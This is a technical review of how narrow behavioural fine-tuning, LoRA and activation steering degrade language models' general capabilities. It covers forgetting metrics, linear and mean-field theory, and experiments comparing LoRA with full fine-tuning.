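# Loss of General Capabilities When Language Models Are Fine-Tuned for a Narrow Behavior

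## Fine-tuning, LoRA, steering and how forgetting is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers often use narrow behavioral fine-tuning to train a single way of responding, such as a persona, a warm tone or a habit of refusing certain requests, rather than to add knowledge of a domain such as law or programming. But the model's general capabilities, including arithmetic, coding and foreign languages, depend on the same weights, so changing them for one behavior can harm the others. Researchers call this decline forgetting and measure it against the same model before fine-tuning.

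The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) comes from the GameMind Lab at Kuaishou, a Chinese video and games company. It describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, to play game characters, using dialogues in which a stronger model played them. Qwen3-8B learned the roles but lost much of its ability to use software tools. Its overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to outside programs, fell from 24.83 to 12.53. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.9% on one set of requests that need a single call, but from 93% to 0.5% on requests that need several calls at once. Part of the training aimed at knowledge of the game's fictional world, so the model was fine-tuned for a domain as well as a behavior.

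Fine-tuning can also reduce arithmetic accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on 15,870 chat conversations with the answers rewritten in a warm voice. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems dropped from 82% to 59%. Training on the same conversations with their original answers lowered accuracy slightly more, to 55%, which suggests that the warm voice did not cause the drop. The warm training also had little effect on two other models. Qwen3-8B lost 3 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.

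Some behavioral training barely affects general capabilities. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), personality training of four models with three to eight billion weights changed 22 of 24 benchmark scores by less than 1.2 points. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 slanted answers about subjects such as economics and music, and its arithmetic score stayed within a point of the original. However, they describe one model, trained on false answers about food safety, as by far the most degraded.

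The problem is much older than these models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) named it "catastrophic interference" in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, and later writers also call it "catastrophic forgetting". French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, then the 17 that involve adding two. Within 15 trials of the new sums, the network could answer none of the old ones.

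### Training methods

Two choices define a fine-tuning run: the objective it trains on, and the weights it may change.

The most common objective is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning. Developers collect example responses, such as a few thousand answers in the persona's voice, and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of the example response y given the prompt x. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

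In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from examples. A grader or a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is on-policy training, meaning that the model trains on its own current output. Kuaishou used reinforcement learning after SFT to stop its characters from rambling and repeating themselves. The tool-calling score neither recovered nor fell further (12.55).

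The simplest approach, full fine-tuning, allows all of a model's weights to change and produces a complete new model for each purpose. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that each adapted copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. The paper proposes low-rank adaptation, which cut the part that differs between copies to about 35 megabytes. The method was designed to save memory and storage, and researchers took up its effect on forgetting later.

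### How LoRA works

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix of 4096 by 4096, an ordinary size in a model with seven billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves this original matrix W₀ frozen and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The developer picks the rank, r, often from 8 to 64. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the run trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

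With a rank of 16, A maps the 4096 input numbers to 16, and B maps those 16 back to 4096. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 independent features of the input and change the output along only 16 independent directions, whatever the training data contain. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix could use up to 4096 of each. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adaptation seldom needs so many, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3.

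The factor α/r scales the correction. With α = 32 and r = 16, the product BA is multiplied by 2. Dividing by r keeps the size of the correction roughly steady when a developer changes the rank. Hu and colleagues note that, under the usual optimizer, changing α has about the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a survey, repeats the common advice to set α to twice the rank, because a constant α can leave a high-rank adapter using few of its directions. In the survey's experiments, LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings.

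A low-rank update can still change a model a lot. A rank-16 update is limited to sixteen directions, but the change along each one can be large. The DeepSeek model whose arithmetic score fell 23 points was fine-tuned with LoRA.

B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, developers can keep the adapter separate, which lets them switch it off, or add it into W₀ so that the model runs no slower than before. If they add it, they can still recover W₀, apart from rounding, by subtracting it again. The original experiments adapted only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends adapting the other large matrices in each layer as well.

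### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations (h), for every token. Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength m, so that h becomes h + m·v. The vector points in the direction of the wanted behavior, and developers usually find it by comparing activations on text that shows the behavior with activations on text that does not. Setting m to zero restores the original model exactly. Switching off an unmerged LoRA adapter does the same, so reversibility is not a reason to prefer steering over such an adapter. For either method, the capability loss that matters is the loss users experience while the behavior is on.

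### Measuring what a model has lost

Most studies measure forgetting by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, before and after training. Five benchmarks are used repeatedly. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, and ARC-Challenge has hard grade-school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday event. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

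Small score differences on such tests may be sampling error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), two models fine-tuned on insecure code scored about 2.3 points lower on a sample of 228 MMLU questions, and the confidence intervals included zero. That sample is too small to establish or rule out a two-point loss.

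A more serious problem is that a benchmark score depends on both the model's skill and how reliably it answers in the expected form. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K in tests by Shi and colleagues, while a Llama model of the same size scored 87% in *More Than Just Style*. Shi and colleagues then raised their model's score to 65% by prompting it to be warm, which cannot have taught it arithmetic. Scores are therefore comparable only within one test set-up, and even there a drop may mean that the model now writes its answers differently. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are less affected by answer format when researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, as Biderman and colleagues did, instead of asking for a written answer.

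Average accuracy can also hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers in a hundred and gains ten others scores the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares results item by item. It defines the forgetting rate as the share of all items that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. Backward transfer minus the forgetting rate equals the change in accuracy.

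On multiple-choice tests, luck produces some of these flips. Two models that guess blindly on two-option questions will show a forgetting rate of 25%, even though no knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If accuracy is a before training and a′ after, luck alone should turn a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′) of answers from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no item improves. Raw forgetting is then 10%, the luck term is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, and the corrected rate is 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which does not match its formula.) The correction also treats guesses before and after training as independent. A lightly fine-tuned model will probably repeat many of its old guesses, so the formula would subtract too much.

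Loss can be used to measure forgetting without a set of test questions. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If loss on text like the earlier training data rises after fine-tuning, the model has become worse at predicting that text. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry, a domain rather than a behavior, and compared its loss on 50,000 examples from its previous instruction training. Loss rose most on the examples that the base model had predicted worst. Loss can reveal changes too small to alter any benchmark answer, but it doesn't show which skill was lost, and after persona training, a new manner of speaking also registers as damage.

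KL divergence directly compares the probabilities two models give to responses. For a given prompt it is the sum, over all possible responses y, of π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)), where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. It is zero only if the two agree completely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL measured on the prompts of the new task predicts how much performance on old tasks drops. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in that drop in a toy experiment with images, and 71% in language models trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. If that held generally, a developer could estimate forgetting without knowing which skills to test.

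Other evidence is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each correlation was based on only six data points. *TMS* (2026) proves that an average score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the average of √(2·KL), but this bound applies only to KL on the test's own prompts, and a KL of 0.02 would still allow a change of 20 percentage points. KL is also a poor fit for personas, because a persona is meant to change the wording of nearly every answer. KL on the training prompts will therefore be high whether or not the model has become worse at arithmetic.

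### The learning-forgetting curve

A measure of forgetting is hard to interpret without a measure of how much the model learned. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model that changes less will forget less. In the extreme case, a method that never updated any weights would forget nothing. The same objection applies to the reported finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, unless both methods learned the same amount.

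To compare methods, researchers plot performance on the training target against retained general capability. Biderman and colleagues draw one point for each length of training, so each method traces a curve as it learns more and forgets more. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and kept only the points where no other setting learned more without also forgetting more. One method is better than another if it retains more general capability at the same level of learning. Test scores can measure learning in code or mathematics, but for a persona or a tone, people or a grading model have to rate how strongly the behavior shows, and such ratings are a less settled measure.

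A result on forgetting can look different when it is reported without how much of the new behavior the model learned. Shi and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model on a smaller set of warm answers, drawn from the same kinds of task as their tests, and its arithmetic stayed at 82%. They credit the match between training data and tests, and they may be right, since ordinary chats with no added warmth had done as much harm as warm ones. But this model rose only from 3.55 to 3.64 on their five-point empathy scale, while the one that lost 23 points on arithmetic reached 4.49. The smaller set also had less than a third as many examples, and some of them were mathematics problems. It remains unknown how much accuracy the model would have lost if data of that kind had been used to bring it to 4.49.

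## Theory: why training on one behavior can disturb unrelated skills

A model's skills share the same weights, so an update learned from persona dialogues also applies when the model processes arithmetic questions or French sentences. The ordinary SFT loss has no term that penalizes changes in the model's answers on these other tasks. How much those answers change depends on the size of the update and on how much it overlaps with the inputs that the other tasks produce, which can be shown with a single linear layer.

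### The change in one layer's output

Take a layer that turns an input x into Wx. Fine-tuning adds ΔW, which for LoRA is (α/r)BA, so the output on the same input changes by ΔWx. The average squared length of that change over old inputs, such as those the layer receives when the model reads arithmetic problems, is

E|ΔWx|² = E[tr(ΔW xxᵀ ΔWᵀ)] = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), with Σ = E[xxᵀ].

The first step holds because the squared length of a vector v equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of vvᵀ. The second holds because ΔW is the same for every input, so the average applies only to xxᵀ. Σ is the second-moment matrix of the old inputs, so aᵀΣa is their average squared component along any unit vector a. Computing Σ requires samples of old inputs, whereas the KL measure of Shenfeld and colleagues requires only prompts from the new task.

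A rank-one update has the form ΔW = baᵀ. It adds b to the output, scaled by the input's dot product with a, so the formula reduces to |b|²·aᵀΣa.

Suppose a layer has two input directions and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), so old inputs are large along the first axis and small along the second. The table compares four updates. The size of each update is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

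| Update | Rank | Size | Mean squared change on old inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit update along the first axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit update along the second axis | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 times the identity | 2 | 0.14 | 0.0101 |
| 0.71 times the identity | 2 | 1 | 0.505 |

The rank-one update along the first axis does about a hundred times as much damage as the small rank-two update. When all the updates are the same size, the rank-two update does more damage than one rank-one update and less than the other. Low rank therefore limits how many directions change but not the damage, which depends on size and overlap. These numbers are only an illustration, since a real layer has thousands of input directions.

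Some overlap is likely because each weight update depends on the input that produced it. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is an error vector times the transposed input, x′ᵀ. Under plain gradient descent on the full matrix, ΔW is a sum of such products, and each one changes the output on an old input x in proportion to the dot product x′·x. Persona training would leave the layer's arithmetic outputs unchanged only if the two kinds of input were orthogonal, which is unlikely when both are text that has passed through the same earlier layers. Real updates follow this pattern only roughly, because the usual optimizer rescales each weight's gradient separately and LoRA's A matrix starts from random values. Some LoRA variants, including the one in *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025), start the adapter in directions in which old inputs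 have only small components.

*SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trace to describe interference between concepts in image generators, and it too presents the linear case as a stylized model. A full network adds two complications. First, later layers may barely respond to the direction b, in which case a large change in this layer does little harm. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) therefore combines the layer's input with the sensitivity of the network's final output to that layer. Second, a layer's inputs shift when fine-tuning changes earlier layers. *SPACE* (2026), which concerns removing concepts from multimodal models, adds a separate term for that shift.

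### From changed outputs to higher loss

A changed output is not always a worse one. To estimate the harm, let L be the loss on an old task, θ the starting weights and Δ the whole fine-tuning update:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the slope of the loss at the starting point, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the gradient term, arguing that long pretraining has made it small. Forgetting is then about half the squared distance moved, times the curvature in the direction of the move. For a single linear layer with squared-error loss, the second-order expansion is exact, and if W starts at the minimum, the loss rises by tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ).

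*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) makes the same assumption about the gradient. The assumption is reasonable for the average loss over pretraining text, but it does not follow for each skill, because the gradients for arithmetic and French can cancel in the average while neither is zero. Instruction and preference training also move a chat model away from its pretraining minimum. If the gradient for a task is not zero, a small update changes the loss on that task in proportion to the update's size, not the square of its size, and can lower that loss.

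A model that starts at a minimum of the old task's loss leaves it once training begins, and each later step can help or hurt the old task. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) tracked this step by step in three small models that learned to classify sentiment and then news topics, which are tasks rather than behaviors. They split each update into the current gradient and momentum, the decaying average of earlier gradients that most optimizers add. In all 13 runs analyzed this way, momentum on balance moved probability away from the old task's answer words, while the current gradient moved it back. The slope at each step accounted for most of the large loss increases they sampled. This is consistent with the expansion around the starting point, because curvature there makes the slope grow as the model moves away.

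Watts and colleagues checked the quadratic estimate on models with 60 million weights that they fine-tuned on code, which is a domain rather than a narrow behavior. The estimate was roughly an upper bound on the measured loss, close at small fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly too high at larger ones. They got better evidence that curvature matters by lowering it in some models, which they pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favors weights whose loss rises little when they are perturbed. After both kinds of model had learned the code equally well, loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.1 in these models and by 0.5 in the ordinary ones. In a model with a billion weights, a late phase of the same method reduced forgetting by 35% after general instruction training. They did not test adapters.

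### A mean-field model of LoRA

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) study how a low-rank change builds up across the layers of a transformer. They treat tokens as particles and layers as steps in time. Each token moves under the combined pull of all the others, called the "mean field". Under the conditions they assume, the tokens gather in clusters, and in the simplest case they all end up pointing in one direction, the leading eigenvector of the attention head's value matrix. A LoRA adapter moves the clusters, and the paper uses that movement as a proxy for forgetting.

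The result on size concerns random adapters that are independent from layer to layer. In a model with L layers, each layer contributes 1/L of the total movement. Independent contributions of size q partly cancel, so together they move a token by about √L × q/L, or q/√L. If q is much smaller than √L, the effect vanishes as the model gets deeper. Once q is comparable to √L, the tokens settle at a lasting distance from their original direction, which is larger when other eigenvalues of the value matrix are close to the leading one. The "phase transition" is a change in how the effect scales with depth, and the theorem gives no exact size at which a real model would fail. The result does not depend on rank, because random updates of equal total size favor no direction.

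The result on depth is that if the value matrix in every layer undergoes the same, small enough change, tokens stay near their original clusters for a stretch of layers. They later leave if the eigenvalues and cluster positions meet further conditions. An example with 20 tokens in two dimensions illustrates this using a value matrix in which one entry falls from 1 to 0.99. A small perturbation that is harmless in a shallow network can therefore be harmful in a deep one.

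The theoretical model is severely simplified, with one attention head, identical in every layer, and no feed-forward layers. Its adapters are either random or the same throughout. It does not represent training, so it cannot predict which update a set of persona dialogues would produce. When Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B, loss on a base dataset depended on the matrices' size and not on their rank, as the theory predicts. With trained LoRA adapters, loss depended on both. The trained updates also overlapped with the leading direction of the value matrices more than random updates would. During training, the first layer whose activations differed from the original model's by more than 20% moved from about layer 28, the last, to about layer 16.

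### Predictions that experiments can test

If forgetting depends mainly on size and overlap, then learning rate, scaling and the overlap between old and new inputs should predict it better than rank alone.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives that one small training step can raise the loss on old data by at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data. The risk of forgetting should therefore be greatest early in training, when the new responses are still improbable. This limit describes the worst case, and actual forgetting may be far below it.

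Scaling gives a cleaner test, because multiplying a finished adapter by a factor s changes neither its rank nor its directions. Near a minimum, the rise in loss should grow with s². Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, scaled a rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on mathematics, a domain rather than a narrow behavior. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text was 6.3 at half strength, 7.2 at full strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at quadruple. A quadratic rise in loss fitted to the two lowest strengths would give about 12 at double strength and about 100 at quadruple. The prediction is nearly right at double strength, but at quadruple strength it fails badly, this time by underestimating the damage.

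Testing whether overlap with old inputs causes forgetting requires comparing two updates of equal rank and size, one along directions that old inputs use heavily and one along directions they seldom use. Xie and Alanwar found that changes to some layers caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as changes of equal size to others, so size alone cannot explain the forgetting. Their comparison comes close to the required test but does not isolate the overlap of inputs.

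Task similarity is a poor substitute for that overlap, since two tasks with similar inputs can require the same outputs or opposite ones. Theories based on task similarity also disagree. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) finds that in a solvable two-layer network, interference peaks at intermediate similarity if the hidden units have not yet specialized in the first task. In the synthetic tests of *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), forgetting instead rises as the two tasks' gradient directions move apart.

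The same two papers differ on rank. In the synthetic tests, forgetting stayed almost constant from rank 1 to rank 32, although the paper's theory allows rank to matter when tasks are similar. Marchetta and colleagues find that learning stops improving once the rank is high enough for the new task, while forgetting keeps growing. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion about excess rank. In its experiments on safety training, which targets a behavior, rank 1 was enough for the best balance of safety and reasoning. These results are all consistent with the output-change formula, because a higher-rank adapter can make changes the task does not need in more directions, and it may also grow larger.

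To isolate the effect of rank, an experiment would have to hold the size of the update fixed, which a fixed learning rate does not do. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the best learning rate stays roughly constant across ranks in some LoRA set-ups and falls in inverse proportion to rank in others. Comparing ranks at one learning rate can therefore put one adapter near its best learning rate and another far from it.

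### What linear theory leaves out

The linear formula describes a finished update to a layer with fixed inputs. It does not imply a limit on model capacity, and it cannot be used to tell whether the model has lost a skill or merely stopped showing it.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the other rules. When given text that used those rules, however, they could still interpret it and predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

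Suppression and the loss of internal representations also depend differently on the learning rate. Steps that keep pointing the same way move the weights a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Steps in random directions mostly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of their number. A consistent gradient drives suppression, so halving the learning rate should double the time it takes. The loss of internal representations should take four times as long, because it comes from accumulated noise. Luo and colleagues found this pattern across three learning rates. It suggests that continuing to train after a persona has settled can keep damaging other skills without further improving the behavior.

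A linear model with fixed features reproduced the timing of suppression only for the lowest level of the grammar, and the authors leave the higher levels as an open problem. They saw the same order of events in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, and its internal representation of French deteriorated later. In their test closest to narrow behavioral fine-tuning, they trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models to prefer one code-formatting style, and the separation between output and internal representation appeared only in limited cases.

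## Training experiments that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether LoRA protects a model's other skills is to fine-tune one copy of the model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, using the same data, and run the same benchmarks on both. The copies differ only in which weights can change and, usually, in the learning rate. Most of the evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting comes from these experiments, but "less forgetting" can mean three different things in them.

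The claim that LoRA does less harm than full fine-tuning can mean that it does less harm at default settings, with the low rank and stopping point a developer would normally choose; after equal training, with the same number of passes over the same data; or at equal target performance, when both models have reached the same score on the new task. Only the last comparison rules out the possibility that LoRA forgot less because it learned less.

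### Llama-2 on code and mathematics

The phrase "learns less and forgets less" comes from Biderman and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two domains, code and mathematics, rather than on behaviors. In each domain they ran both SFT and continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict raw text instead of example responses. For SFT they used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers and 103 million tokens of math word problems with worked solutions. For continued pretraining they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of mathematical web pages.

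Each length of training produced one fully fine-tuned model and three LoRA models, with ranks of 16, 64 and 256. SFT lasted from 1 to 16 epochs (passes over the data). The adapters covered all the large matrices in each layer, and the scaling factor α was twice the rank. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, measured how well the models learned code, and GSM8K measured how well they learned mathematics. The measure of retained capability was mean accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Random guessing would average about 33%.

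Forgetting was worst in SFT on code. After one epoch, the fully fine-tuned model scored 59.5% on the retained tests, and all three LoRA models scored about 65%. After 16 epochs, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4%, not far above guessing, while LoRA scored 50.9% at rank 64 and 60.9% at rank 16. LoRA therefore forgot less at default settings and after equal training, but at these two ranks it also learned less. After four epochs, LoRA solved 35.8% of HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning.

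At rank 256, LoRA learned as much code from SFT as full fine-tuning did, so the two can be compared at equal target performance. For each kind of training, the table compares them first at the same length of training and then at the closest available target scores. All scores are percentages, taken or rounded from Biderman and colleagues' results.

| Training | Matched on | Full: target | Full: retained | LoRA: target | LoRA: retained |
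| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, SFT | Length (4 epochs) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Code, SFT | Target score (full 8 epochs, LoRA 4) | 49.7 | 44.6 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Code, continued pretraining | Length (20 billion tokens) | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Code, continued pretraining | Target score (full 4 billion, LoRA 20 billion) | 21.8 | 59.9 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, SFT | Length (4 epochs) | 64.2 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
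| Mathematics, SFT | Target score (full 1 epoch, LoRA 2) | 60.4 | 59.8 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | Length (20 billion tokens) | 29.3 | 61.8 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | Target score (full 4 billion, LoRA 16 billion) | 22.4 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 62.0 |

In SFT on code, LoRA retained 18.5 points more than full fine-tuning at the same HumanEval score. The match is approximate because HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about four points. A closer match would not remove the gap, because full fine-tuning was already below LoRA's 63.1% after its first epoch. The match may also depend on how solutions are sampled. When Biderman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions, the fully fine-tuned model solved more problems than rank-256 LoRA after four epochs, at least when each model had only a few attempts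 per problem.

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA preserves general capabilities better than full fine-tuning, but most of this advantage disappears when the two methods are compared at similar coding scores. After 20 billion tokens, LoRA scored seven points higher on general capabilities. Full fine-tuning had nearly matched LoRA's HumanEval score with a fifth of the data, and LoRA's lead at that matched score was under two points. Biderman and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods in these runs, although LoRA's best rate in their SFT tests was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so LoRA may have learned code more slowly than it could have.

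On mathematics, LoRA's advantage was small or absent. In SFT, retained capability differed by at most a point between the two methods, and full fine-tuning did better at higher target scores. After two epochs, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% on GSM8K with 59.9% retained. LoRA at rank 256 scored 62.5% with the same 59.9% retained, and never scored above 63.4%. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning learned much more than LoRA without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

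Mathematics written in English may be closer than code to what the model had already learned. The web pages were mostly ordinary English sentences, so training on them may also have given the model practice in some of the tested skills. Each entry in the table comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

### Regularization, variety and general chat data

LoRA might protect a model simply by restraining training, as many older techniques do. To check this, Biderman and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on the code SFT data with two strengths each of weight decay, which shrinks weights toward zero, and attention dropout, which randomly removes connections between tokens during training. Both techniques produced about as much learning and forgetting as plain full fine-tuning, except that results with weight decay deteriorated from the eighth epoch. LoRA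 at rank 256 learned as much as any of these models and forgot less. The experiment did not test methods designed to prevent forgetting, such as those that pull the weights back toward their original values.

The experiments also measured the variety of the models' answers, which accuracy scores don't show. Each model wrote 50 solutions to every HumanEval problem. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct solutions than the original Llama-2, and the LoRA models fell in between. This was true of both correct and incorrect solutions. The count is crude, because two programs that differ only in formatting count as distinct.

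Their experiment closest to behavioral training used Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples that combine conversations with mathematics, science and code. GPT-4 rated the models' conversation on 80 questions. The original model scored 2.74, and every fine-tuned model scored between 5.6 and 6.0, with no clear difference between the methods. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had forgotten slightly less than LoRA, retaining 66.0% against 64.9% to 65.3%. After six epochs, it had forgotten more, retaining 62.1% against 65.7% for LoRA at rank 16.

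LoRA therefore forgot less when both methods were trained for the same long period on general chat data, but this advantage had little practical value. The fully fine-tuned model's conversation score hardly changed after the second epoch (5.83, then 5.84 and 5.86). Stopping full fine-tuning at that point would have produced a model that conversed about as well as the LoRA models, forgot about as little, and scored 32.4% on GSM8K, compared with 28.0% for the best rank-16 LoRA model.

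### How much less LoRA learns

Later experiments on newer models found a much smaller gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The supervised fine-tuning data covered general instruction following and reasoning. The company tried several learning rates for every condition and measured learning by loss.

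High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines' explanation is that an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning until the data contain more information than its weights can hold. This fits the results of Biderman and colleagues, whose low-rank adapters fell furthest behind on code.

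To match full fine-tuning, LoRA also had to cover the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even at a rank that gave them about as many trainable weights. Averaging each update over a large batch of examples also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

Rank hardly matters at the start of training. An adapter's contribution, BA/r, is the average of r rank-one terms, and the expected first update to each term is the same, so the expected update to the average is the same whether r is 1 or 256. By this reasoning, a short run on a small set of persona responses should learn nearly the same amount at every rank, which gives no reason to expect a low rank alone to prevent forgetting.

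O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four customer tasks, including technical support and property leasing. They trained Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 examples for each task. Full fine-tuning reached the same or a lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The difference in loss narrowed from 0.008 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest.

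Thinking Machines found that LoRA's learning rate should be about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues found that it should be about 33 times. A comparison that gives both methods the same learning rate will therefore usually leave LoRA undertrained, and an undertrained model tends to forget less. Both studies show that LoRA often learns as much as full fine-tuning on small datasets, which makes it easier for the two methods to reach equal target performance, but neither study tested whether LoRA forgets less.

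Low forgetting can be misleading when LoRA also learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on a series of text-classification tasks. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned models still had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, so they must have learned the tasks considerably better to begin with. This result supports the claim about default settings but not the one about equal target performance.

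### Forgetting at equal target performance

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets, and most studies choose it by the score on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* instead compares LoRA with full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates, using several checkpoints from each run. It tests GPT-2-small, which has 123 million weights, and Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2-small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in Llama-2-7B.

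The same experiments reproduced the earlier pattern, in which LoRA learned less and forgot less, when they compared the methods only at the learning rate that gave each its best target score. The paper's explanation is that full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. A comparison that uses one rate for each method therefore depends on where that rate falls on the method's learning-forgetting curve.

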